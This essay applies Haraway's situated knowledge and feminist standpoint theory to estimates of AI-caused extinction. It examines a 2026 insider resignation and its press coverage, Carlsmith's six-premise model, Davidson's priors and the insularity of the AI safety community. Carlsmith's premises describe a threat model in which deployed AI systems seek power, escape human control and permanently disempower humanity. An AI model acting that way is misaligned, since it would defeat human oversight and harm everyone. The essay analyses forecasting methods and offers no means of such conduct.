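# Standpoint theory and situated knowledge as a critique of AI catastrophe forecasting

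## Catastrophe estimates and the theory of situated knowledge

AI catastrophe forecasting is the practice of estimating the probability that artificial intelligence will kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. AI researchers, professional forecasters and staff at AI companies all make such estimates. Standpoint theory is a body of work in feminist philosophy, begun in the 1970s, about how people's social position affects what they can know. Few authors have explicitly applied the theory to these forecasts. A standpoint theorist could object that a figure such as 10% reads like a view from nowhere, although it came from a particular person with a particular job and circle of colleagues.

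The forecasts reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training language models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that works on making AI systems act in line with human goals, supported him in a reply reproduced in Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026). "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, putting his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but he considered the risk from existing models low.

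The statement changed as others repeated it. Maxwell's summary qualifies the 10% with "without proper safeguards", a condition that Hubinger did not state. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then shortened the period from ten years to four by giving the deadline as 2030, perhaps because Coxon had written of the end of the decade.

Most of the dispute that followed was about what kind of claim Hubinger had made. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called it a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. Others thought the percent sign misled people. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, objected to presenting subjective hunches as figures that look objective, and Shendruk wrote that the number's authority comes from the speaker's reputation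 because no data support it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that people without technical training mistake an alignment lead's "10%" for an expert estimate, when no field has a record of predicting such an event.

Insiders and outsiders read these figures differently. Inside a lab, as Axios explained, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, but people outside hear what they would hear if an aircraft maker's head of safety gave one-in-ten odds of disaster. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, is useful here because it comes from a community where people exchange such numbers freely. Valentine grants that among his peers a 20% chance of extinction means something like "unlikely but far from impossible". But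 most people meet probabilities in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, where some known procedure produced the figure, and they reasonably assume one here. A speaker can add that no good model exists, but Valentine notes that people who quote the figure usually leave this caveat out.

Critics also questioned the speakers' position. Some sceptics called the warnings marketing for companies about to sell shares. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic quoted by Wright, answered that he and his colleagues are simply scared. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Coxon acted in good faith but still thinks that the atmosphere of the labs "will inevitably distort any human's understanding of technical progress". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, likewise holds that working in the industry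 makes people less reliable commentators on it. Lambert does not draw on standpoint theory, but his complaint is about social position, because he holds that where people work changes what they believe, even if they are honest.

### What the figures report

Such a figure is usually called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term began in the late 2000s as an in-joke among rationalists, an online community that tends to reason in explicit probabilities. It has no fixed definition. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of all humans within ten years. Wright compares it with an earlier Hubinger figure of around 80%, but the earlier figure was for "existential risk", a wider category that usually includes futures where people survive but permanently lose control,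 so the two figures do not show that he changed his mind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which might or might not include extinction. Lambert complains about this looseness and credits Hubinger with at least saying plainly what he meant.

Hubinger reported a credence, which is a probability understood as one person's degree of belief. One standard way to explain what a credence means is to compare it with a lottery. Someone whose credence in an event is 10% would be indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 balls, ten of them red, is red. For extinction, this comparison is only a thought experiment, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. The rules of probability constrain a person's credences, so nobody can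 consistently give 10% to extinction within a decade and 5% to extinction within a century. But the rules fix very little else, and two people can follow them, look at the same evidence, and arrive at 1% and 60%.

Hubinger's figure is a true report of his state of mind if he was sincere. Critics and defenders disagree about whether it also gives anyone else a reason to believe the same.

Expert elicitation tries to avoid relying on one person's judgement by asking a chosen group for their credences and, usually, combining them. Somebody has to word the question, select the participants and choose a rule for combining answers, often the median. Shendruk describes a large exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022 with 169 participants, in which the highest group median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 4.75%. She argues that pooling many baseless numbers produces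 one baseless number. That is right if the individual answers contain no information, or if they all err in the same direction for the same reason. If each answer contains a little independent information, pooling helps because some of the errors cancel. Her objection therefore depends on how informative the individual judgements are and how alike the people making them are.

### Why past frequencies cannot supply the number

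Many probabilities are estimated by counting past cases. The Cosmos Institute's essay recalls John Graunt, a London merchant who studied parish death records in 1662 and found that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. Shendruk likewise contrasts human extinction with plane crashes, whose odds are based on a century of safety data. There are no recorded cases of human extinction, and there could hardly be any, since people would have to survive to record them.

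A count of zero does not by itself rule out a calculation. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for this situation. Suppose *n* trials have gone by without the event, and suppose that at the outset every possible underlying rate was equally likely. Then the chance of at least one occurrence in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). The trouble is deciding what a trial is. Treat each of the seventy years since the 1956 workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name as a trial, and the chance of extinction in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. Treat each of the roughly 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* as a trial, and it is 10/300,011, or about 0.003%. The formula is the same and so is the record of no extinctions, yet one answer is almost four thousand times the other. Nothing in the record favours either way of counting. (None of the September critics uses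 this calculation, and it is an accident of the example that 12% lands near Hubinger's figure.)

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two academics, oppose the use of these figures in public policy. Their AI as Normal Technology article *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists three ways a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective estimation. Induction runs into the difficulty just described. Deduction would need a theory of how advanced AI behaves, comparable to the physics behind a weather forecast. Wright observes that nobody has such a theory, including researchers at the leading labs, which leaves forecasters with subjective estimation.

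In other fields, subjective estimates can earn trust through a track record. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, asked people for exact predictions with deadlines, then waited to see who was right. This tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that "set a deadline and wait" is an unsatisfactory method when the prediction is the death of everyone. He also describes a newer project involving Tetlock that forecasts smaller AI disasters, such as a thousand deaths, on the reasoning that these can be observed and might tell us something about larger ones. The project may help a little. On extinction itself, Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give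 a sensible estimate".

The number therefore rests on somebody's judgement. For Wright and Shendruk, that is more or less enough to dismiss it. Donna Haraway's work makes it harder to dismiss the number on that ground alone, because she held that all knowledge, including laboratory science, comes from somebody's point of view.

### Haraway and the god trick

*Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) begins with a difficulty in feminist thinking about science. Feminist critics had used social constructionism, the view that scientific claims are products of persuasion and power, to contest the claims of hostile sciences. But if every claim to truth is a power move, feminists lose their own grounds for saying that the sciences had got women wrong. The other option was to insist on better science and a real world that it could describe correctly, which risked bringing back the picture of the scientist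 as a neutral observer. Haraway wanted both an account of how history shapes every knower and a "no-nonsense commitment to faithful accounts of a 'real' world".

Haraway argued that Western science has used vision as a metaphor for leaving the body behind, so that the observer sees everything without being seen. She called this "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere" and tied it to social positions, such as Man and White, that count as normal and so go unremarked. Her example is a *National Geographic* centenary volume that placed colour pictures of the outer planets next to pictures of cells inside the body. The volume presented both as direct views, although technicians had assembled the planet pictures from digital signals and the cell pictures using lasers and electron microscopes, making choices at every stage.

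Actual seeing never works like the trick. A dog has few retinal cells for colour and a large neural apparatus for smell, an insect has compound eyes, and a spy satellite registers what its builders designed it to register. Each misses some features of the world but can be accurate about the ones it picks out. Haraway concluded that an accurate picture always comes from a particular apparatus in a particular place, and that one has to know which in order to judge it. The essay's most quoted sentence makes this point: "only partial perspective promises objective vision". The thesis of situated knowledge is that what people know, and how they know it, depends on their bodily, social and historical position, and Haraway took objectivity to consist in such knowledge.

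Haraway objected to knowledge claims that nobody can locate, and called them irresponsible in the literal sense of "unable to be called into account". If a claim comes from no identifiable position, there is no one to ask what they looked at and what they could not see from there.

Haraway rejected relativism, the view that every perspective is as good as any other, calling it "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". She counted both relativism and the belief in disembodied objectivity as god tricks, because both treat location as if it made no difference. She thought there was good reason to prefer the viewpoints of subjugated people, who have had cause to notice when the powerful claim to see everything. But she cautioned that these viewpoints are "not 'innocent' positions", that seeing from below takes skill, and that outsiders who claim to speak from such positions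 may be romanticising them or taking them over.

Haraway was writing about satellites, microscopes and the military science of the Reagan years, so applying her argument to p(doom) is a reconstruction. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", which makes the estimate a located claim, tied to a named person and an employer. The nearest thing to a god trick came afterwards, when people dropped the "I" and repeated the figure as the chance that AI kills everyone. But Haraway asked for more than an admission of partiality. Hubinger's short post does little to explain what he has seen that others have not, which assumptions most affect the figure, or what would change it, as he would have to do to be answerable in her sense.

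Haraway was hostile to wholes "built out of summing and subsuming parts", which gives reason to doubt that an elicitation can remedy the narrowness of individual credences by combining them into one median. The median has no social location of its own, so readers can tell whose perspectives it reflects only if the organisers publish who took part and how the answers differed by group.

Her argument also weakens some of the critics' objections. If all knowledge is situated, showing that p(doom) comes from somebody's judgement is not enough to discredit it, because claims that everyone accepts also come from somebody's judgement. The critic has to show a further problem with these judgements in particular. Narayanan and Kapoor try to do this by arguing that forecasters of AI extinction have no special evidence or models to draw on. Shendruk's remark that "a fresher hunch is still just a hunch"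 identifies no such problem, and taken literally it would leave no way to tell a well-informed guess from an idle one.

### The three claims of standpoint theory

Haraway drew on standpoint theory but kept some distance from it. The theory goes back to Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the slave comes to understand the relation better than the master does. Marx and then Georg Lukács applied this idea to class, arguing that workers who grasp their shared place in production can see how capitalism works, while owners see only its surface. Feminist scholars adapted the idea from the 1970s on. Nancy Hartsock, a political philosopher, gave women's work of raising children and caring for bodies the role Marx had given factory labour. The sociologist Dorothy Smith made women's place a starting point for social inquiry, and Patricia Hill Collins, also a sociologist, showed how stereotypes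 such as the faithful Black servant constrain what anyone, including Black women, can know about Black women's lives. Sandra Harding brought the argument into the philosophy of science and called for what she termed "strong objectivity".

All of them used "standpoint" in a narrow sense, to mean a critical understanding that a group works out from its shared social position through collective political effort. Harding distinguished this from a perspective, which anyone can have by opening their eyes. Being poor, a woman, or a citizen of a country with no AI industry does not by itself give someone a standpoint.

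The opening of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* divides the theory into three claims. People often run them together, so it helps to give each a name:

- Situatedness: what people know depends on their social position.
- Advantage: marginalised groups occupy positions from which they can more readily notice certain things and ask certain questions.
- Starting point: research, above all research on power, should begin from the lives of marginalised people.

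The situatedness claim describes how knowledge comes about, and the starting-point claim is advice about how to inquire. The advantage claim is supposed to lead from the first to the second, as an example that the encyclopedia takes from Terri Elliot shows. One person walks up to a building and sees the entrance. Another arrives in a wheelchair and sees a flight of stairs with no ramp. What each notices depends on their situation, which is situatedness. The wheelchair user is better placed than others to know how the building excludes people, so she has an epistemic advantage on that subject. According to the starting-point claim, someone studying access to public buildings would therefore do well to begin with her.

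All three hold in that example, but they need not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* uses the example of a lock, which is a frustrating obstacle to a thief and a source of security to its owner. Their situations shape how they see the lock, but neither situation makes them better placed to say how strong it is, so knowledge can be situated without giving anyone an advantage. The history of the field supports this distinction. Three feminist traditions (standpoint theory, postmodernism and empiricism) all accept that knowledge is situated, but only standpoint theory is built around a claim of advantage.

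People who are not marginalised can also have an epistemic advantage. Car mechanics, for example, know better than car owners what is wrong with a car because of the work they do. Suppose for the sake of argument that the best evidence about whether AI will escape human control comes from daily work with unreleased models, and that access to those models depends on having a job at one of a few companies. What people know about the danger would then depend heavily on their social position, so situatedness would be true. But marginalised groups would have no advantage on this subject, and the usual reason for beginning the inquiry from their lives would not apply. Because this supposition is consistent, situatedness does not entail the other two claims.

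The September argument can be read as a quarrel over whether the supposition is true. Both sides accept that a forecaster's position matters, but they disagree about whether it makes his estimate more or less reliable. People who gave Hubinger's figure extra weight because of his job were treating him as the mechanic. Ball and Lambert thought the job counted against him, although Lambert concedes that early insiders have forecast AI's capabilities better than he did. That is some evidence that insiders have an advantage in forecasting capabilities, but the advantage does not necessarily extend to forecasting extinction, which also depends on what governments, armies and ordinary users do.

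The claim that research should start from marginalised people's lives also does not follow directly from the claim that they have an epistemic advantage. A group may know something that others do not, yet researchers may do well enough by learning it from them halfway through a project. Conversely, a forecaster who doubts that marginalised people know more about AI might still start from their lives, because they stand to lose most or because nobody has yet asked their questions. Standpoint theorists usually limit the advantage they claim to politically contested matters connected with a group's own subordination, and it is far from obvious whether human extinction caused by AI is such a matter.

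The claim that knowledge is situated supports only a modest conclusion about p(doom) estimates, which is that forecasters make them from particular social positions and that those positions matter. It doesn't settle whether to discard the estimates or to involve more people in making them. A critic who wants to discard them must also assume that no one, from any position, can judge the question well enough to put a number on it. Wanting more people involved requires almost the opposite assumption, that those now absent would improve the judgement.

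## How an estimate can carry its author's social position

The claim that a forecaster's social position matters means little unless someone can show where it affects the estimate. The philosopher Alison Adam did this for an AI system in 1998. She studied Cyc, a project begun in 1984 whose engineers typed in facts by hand to give a computer common sense. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) recounts one of her examples, an entry to the effect that an American driver is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. The engineers had labelled it "knowledge" rather than "belief". Adam pointed out that a driver's age, race, gender and type of car may also affect the odds of a ticket. The entry looked uncontroversial to its writers, who were mostly white, middle-class men.

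Adam's criticism works because she found a particular entry and a particular thing that the engineers had never had to notice. A critic could search a catastrophe estimate in the same way if its author had shown the reasoning behind it. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report is a good example because it shows this reasoning, although its numbers are now old. Carlsmith is a philosopher who was then working at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research. He was not writing about standpoint theory, so applying it to his report is a reconstruction. People could accept most of what the search finds whether they want to abandon such numbers, involve more people in making them, or keep them as they are.

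### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) asked how likely it is that AI systems will escape human control and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith divided the scenario into six premises and gave each a credence, assuming all the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these credences gives the probability that all six premises are true.

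| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Premises 4 and 5 raised | Premises 1 and 3 lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 40% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 40% | 20% |
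| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 85% | 65% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5.1%** | **10.1%** | **1.6%** |

Carlsmith rounded his product to about 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%. The two right-hand columns are invented variations that nobody has put forward as forecasts.

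### Choosing the outcome and the comparisons

Before estimating anything, Carlsmith had to decide what to count. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, he took an existential catastrophe to be an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He left out disasters in which AI puts the wrong human beings in power, so a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent would add nothing to his 5%. He stated this restriction openly and had a reason for it, since he wanted to examine one argument at a time. But a forecaster who had grown up in a police state might well have started with the dictatorship. (Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers on existential risk, have criticised the field's definitions more generally.)

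Premise 6 brings a value judgement directly into the calculation, because it depends on how bad it would be for human beings to lose power for good. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Their combined estimate for premise 6 was 40%, against his 95%. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023), he gave this as one reason not to defer to them, because he regards the premise as largely a matter of ethics. Replacing 95% with 40% in his calculation, and changing nothing else, lowers the total from 5.1% to 2.2%. More than half of the estimate therefore depends on a value judgement that a record of accurate forecasting does not particularly qualify someone to make.

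The trillion-dollar threshold in premise 4 gives less weight to harm in poor countries, though it looks more neutral. Carlsmith noted for scale that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, roughly a sixth of the threshold. A sum of this kind mostly counts destroyed property and lost income, so the same storm costs more in a rich country than in a poor one, and AI failures could ruin several poor countries without reaching a trillion dollars. Dollar losses are a unit of measurement that seems natural from the user's own position, which is close to what Adam found in Cyc. The effect on the final figure is probably small, though, because anything on its way to disempowering all of humanity would pass the threshold by almost any measure.

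The choice of comparison cases may matter more. Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination and cited climate change. He might have been more hopeful if he had first thought of the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. One of the report's anonymous reviewers considered the climate comparison misleading, because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build advanced AI. That objection can be argued on its merits, but a forecaster's life may affect which case comes to mind first and whether anyone nearby is likely to suggest another.

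### Dividing the event into steps

The number of premises also affects the estimate. Carlsmith acknowledged that people judging a later premise may not fully imagine that the earlier ones have come true, and that they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 80% for a single premise cannot reach more than about 51% overall with three premises, or 26% with six. But a forecaster who judges the whole story at once may overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises and again got about 5%, though he conceded that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

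Good Judgment's panel was less consistent. Its median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but its direct answer for the whole argument was 1%, about five times as high. Part of the gap may be statistical, since multiplying medians doesn't generally give the median of the products.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation long known for pessimism about AI, argued that Carlsmith's method biases the result downwards. A forecaster has to decide how far to correct for this, and colleagues can influence the decision. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, wrote in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) that he felt social pressure in his own circle to treat Soares's objection as having settled the matter. He would have preferred to give some weight to the objection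 and some to the possibility that doom does require many steps.

Outside review did little to test how Carlsmith had divided the event into premises. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for a rough probability on each one. This made disagreements easy to locate, but a reviewer who would have divided the future differently had to translate their view into his terms or decline to answer. Soares partly declined, and gave one figure for several premises together.

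### Judgements about institutions and judgements about technology

The variation that doubles Carlsmith's estimate changes only premises 4 and 5, and his reasons for those two figures were largely about institutions. He expected smaller accidents to give warning and companies to have strong commercial and legal reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But he also expected less responsible developers to take risks and pressure the others to follow. Someone who has watched officials ignore years of warnings about a flood defence might find 85% and 60% more realistic, and would then arrive at 10% without disagreeing with Carlsmith about how AI works.

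Experience of institutions doesn't always make people more pessimistic. A person who has seen how quickly a government moves against threats to its own power might expect it to shut down a rogue system early, and so lower both figures. Two people from equally marginalised groups could each have had one of these experiences.

The variation that brings the estimate down to 1.6% looks more technical. Premise 1 is about the pace and cost of AI progress. A 40% credence in it was a reasonable dissent in 2021 but is much harder to defend after five years of rapid advances. Premise 3 depends heavily on how difficult it is to control what a trained system ends up pursuing. It also draws on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues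 that none of the leading defences of the thesis establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophe. If Thorstad is right, everybody should lower their credence in premises 3 and 4, whatever their background. Anyone who thinks he is wrong needs a better defence of the thesis, which facts about his career would not provide.

The technical premises involve some judgements about institutions. Premise 3 depends partly on whether a flawed system would still look attractive to deploy, and Carlsmith considered regulation, legal liability and public backlash when assessing this. Technical judgement also depends on access to models. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

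Once the credences are multiplied, nobody can tell the two kinds of judgement apart. Halving premise 3 to 20% and doubling premise 5 to 80% leaves the product at 5.1%. A forecaster with those figures would trust engineers more than Carlsmith does, and the world's ability to recover from a disaster much less, but would report the same p(doom). The reviewers of his report also had reasons that can't be recovered from their totals. Soares ended above 77%, and expected civilisation to respond so incompetently that even a modest technical problem could be fatal. Thorstad ended at 0.00002%, mainly because he gave premise 3 a credence of 0.1% and premise 5 one of 0.5%. A critic who wants to know whether experience of institutions affected an estimate needs the credence for each premise, which most people who state a p(doom) never publish.

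### Which arguments reach the forecaster

Carlsmith himself said that the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues "heavily selected" for being worried about it. He expected this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct, and said he had tried "hazily" to allow for it. The people he thanked for comments include Evan Hubinger, whose 10% estimate set off the argument of September 2026, and Ben Garfinkel, who has publicly questioned the classic arguments for AI risk and who put the total at 0.4% in his review.

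In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. These communities had formed around effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future) and the study of existential risk. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, describes the 2024 paper as an ethnography based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

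Ahmed and colleagues analysed four activities through which the community develops and spreads its ideas: online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prizes. They ask readers to imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Such a student meets the definitions, the standard arguments and the usual replies to objections in much the same places. Forecasts turn the shared concerns into numbers that outsiders can quote, and prizes direct effort towards questions that a sponsor has already judged important.

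Their framework comes from the study of epistemic cultures, the practices by which expert groups produce and approve knowledge, and not from standpoint theory. They set out to describe one community in depth and did not do a comparable study of others, such as the researchers who work on AI's present-day harms. This makes it difficult to tell how unusual the community is, since other experts, such as cardiologists, also have their own jargon, meetings and trusted colleagues. They also did not measure whether taking part changes anyone's probability of catastrophe.

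Money and friendship reinforce these ties. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, reports that the foundation alone has committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Researchers and funders often share offices, friends and partners. The AI Alignment Forum, one of the field's main places for discussion, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough to qualify.

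Carlsmith wrote his report in this setting. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls that he belonged to a team set up to investigate the beliefs behind the foundation's priorities, and that an early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". A critic will notice that the list contains no "AI late" or "AI manageable". But the team also wanted outsiders who distrusted the foundation to be able to follow its reasoning and show where it went wrong. Haraway asked for knowledge claims whose makers can be held accountable, and Carlsmith goes a good way towards that by publishing six premises with a reason for each.

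Sempere described how a community like this can mislead even its most careful members. A small group of intelligent people had spent years producing arguments that AI will be catastrophic, and he knew of no group that had put the same effort into arguing against that view. People who find the case absurd when they first hear it seldom spend years refuting it, so the best version of the sceptical case never gets written. One of his fellow forecasters compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith greatly outnumber full-time critics and so have an answer ready for every common objection.

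An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are twenty independent arguments, ten for doom and ten against, and each argument for doom multiplies the odds by 1.5 while each argument against divides them by 1.5. Someone who starts at 10% and hears all twenty will finish at 10%, but someone who starts there and hears eight arguments for doom and two against will finish at 56%, even after weighing every argument correctly. The remedy is to ask how people searched for the arguments, and to discount accordingly if they searched mostly on one side.

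The discussion Sempere quotes includes a counterexample to this reasoning. Defenders of evolution once had the same advantage over creationists in prepared answers, and they were right. Sempere also admitted that he was largely reacting to views he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. His doubts led him to reject doom estimates of 70% or 80%, but his own was still about 10%.

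He also suspected social pressure, because people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area so often became more worried about AI. Academics faced pressure in the other direction. Transformer reports that until recently most of them dismissed the field as very fringe, and one professor compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A university researcher who privately thought the risk was 10% therefore had good reason to keep quiet about it.

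### The forecaster who knows almost nothing

Every forecaster also needs a prior, the credence held before considering a given piece of evidence. If social life biases priors, one response is to imagine a forecaster cut off from society. Tom Davidson, a colleague on Carlsmith's team, did nearly this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually taken to have begun. Once a year this person learns how much research and computing power has gone into AI, and whether anyone has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well and as cheaply as a human. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign, in 2021, to AGI arriving by a given date.

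This person has no employer, no friends in the field and no knowledge of any argument about how AI works. It would be hard to come closer to a view from nowhere. (The forecast is only about when AGI will arrive, so it bears on Carlsmith's first premise and not on the rest.)

Davidson started from Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after *n* failures, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). If each year since 1956 is a trial, there were 64 failures by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%. He rejected this result because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is far too high. In his version, the user chooses the first-year chance, 1/*X*, and in the simplest case the formula becomes *m*/(*n* + *m* + *X* − 1). The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 9% if *X* is 100, 4% if *X* is 300, and 1.5%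 if *X* is 1,000. Three forecasters who chose these values would differ by up to a factor of six, despite having the same yearly evidence, because each chose a different *X* before seeing it.

Davidson chose *X* by looking at comparable cases, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Someone has to judge that AI in 1956 was a serious field with a feasible goal, which people disputed even then. He set other inputs by intuition. His central estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%, and he wrote that different people using the same method would get different results.

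Davidson has a good defence against the charge that the device is a god trick. He used the isolated forecaster to separate what the bare historical record supports from what people believe for other reasons, so that they could then update on further evidence. He never suggested that anybody could occupy the forecaster's position. He also argued that AI research doesn't literally have to be a series of trials, as the model treats it, because the choice of inputs affects the answer much more than the form of the model does. And he provided an online tool so that readers could enter their own inputs.

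A critic of the field could use the isolated forecaster as a baseline. Davidson's central figure for AGI by 2100 was 20%, and Carlsmith gave 65% to a somewhat different kind of system by 2070. Most of the gap that remains after allowing for the different definitions must come from things Carlsmith had learned or assumed that the isolated forecaster had not. The critic could go through these one by one, since some would be good evidence about AI and others might be the habits of Carlsmith's circle.

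### From credence to headline

When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the premises, the total probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. He gave numbers because he considered phrases such as "significant risk" even less informative, but he asked readers to treat the figures as tentative.

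Carlsmith's warnings were not always repeated with his estimate. *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary written for a course on AI safety, opens with the report's conclusion that advanced AI has a roughly 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2070, and adds that Carlsmith later raised this to more than 10%. The opening leaves out his mood, the range up to 40%, and the fact that his 5% covered only catastrophes caused by AI systems seeking power. A student who starts there gets a broader and firmer claim than he made. These omissions didn't require a motive, because a summary has to be short and a percentage is easy to repeat.

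### Whether position made a difference

The fact that Carlsmith's social position could have affected his estimate is not evidence that it did. His circle of worried colleagues could have raised his figure, but he knew about this problem and may have overcorrected for it, or lowered his answer so that sceptical readers would take him seriously. The 2022 revision doesn't settle the matter. His figure at least doubled in about a year while he kept the same employer, so a change of job can't explain the increase, but new evidence or continued immersion among the same people could.

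Agreement between forecasters is just as ambiguous. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Carlsmith thanked, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned probabilities to the six premises before looking at Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, and on reflection thought it should be nearer 4%. He and Carlsmith may both have judged the evidence well, but they may also have learned to judge it from the same people. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing forecasters who differ in social position but are otherwise alike, and even a difference between groups would not show which group was closer to the truth.

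In November 2025 Carlsmith moved to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Before the move, he wrote that a company can be an echo chamber, that owning its shares might distort his views, and that he would try to stay in touch with people who think differently. He also would not rule out learning things there that would bring his opinions closer to those of his new colleagues. If his estimate has changed since, the people around him may have influenced him or he may have seen more of the evidence, and he might not be able to tell which.

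## The case for giving up the numbers

If even a careful forecaster can't tell whether evidence or colleagues changed his mind, one response is to stop using numerical forecasts. Several critics recommend something close to this. Some object to the political effect of the numbers or to the ideology of the people who produce them, and others think no reliable method could produce them. A standpoint theorist could use these arguments, though the critics themselves don't argue from standpoint theory.

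### Numbers that close a debate

In *The Doom Franchise*, Ben Recht (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the political argument. He compares people who predict AI doom with earlier movements that expected the end of the world. He thinks the AI predictions differ because charts, numbers and simulations give them an "illusory objectivity". He cites as a precedent *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that used a computer simulation called World3 to forecast environmental collapse. He says the simulation gave an air of scientific rigour to Paul Ehrlich's rough calculation that the world would run out of food in the 1970s.

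The precedent shows that a forecast can look rigorous and still be wrong, but not how often this happens. Recht notes that climate activists also talk about exponentials and simulated disasters, and he has more sympathy for them. Climate models have predicted global temperatures fairly well. So a reader can't tell from the charts alone whether a forecast deserves trust.

Recht's complaint about who gets to decide does not depend on whether the forecast is right. Following Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, he argues that putting a number on a danger turns a public decision into a technical one, so that only people with certain expertise may take part, although the decision affects everybody. Even if everyone agreed on a 2% chance of catastrophe, they would need more than expertise in machine learning to decide whether new medicines and wealth are worth that risk, and whether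 anyone may accept it on behalf of others.

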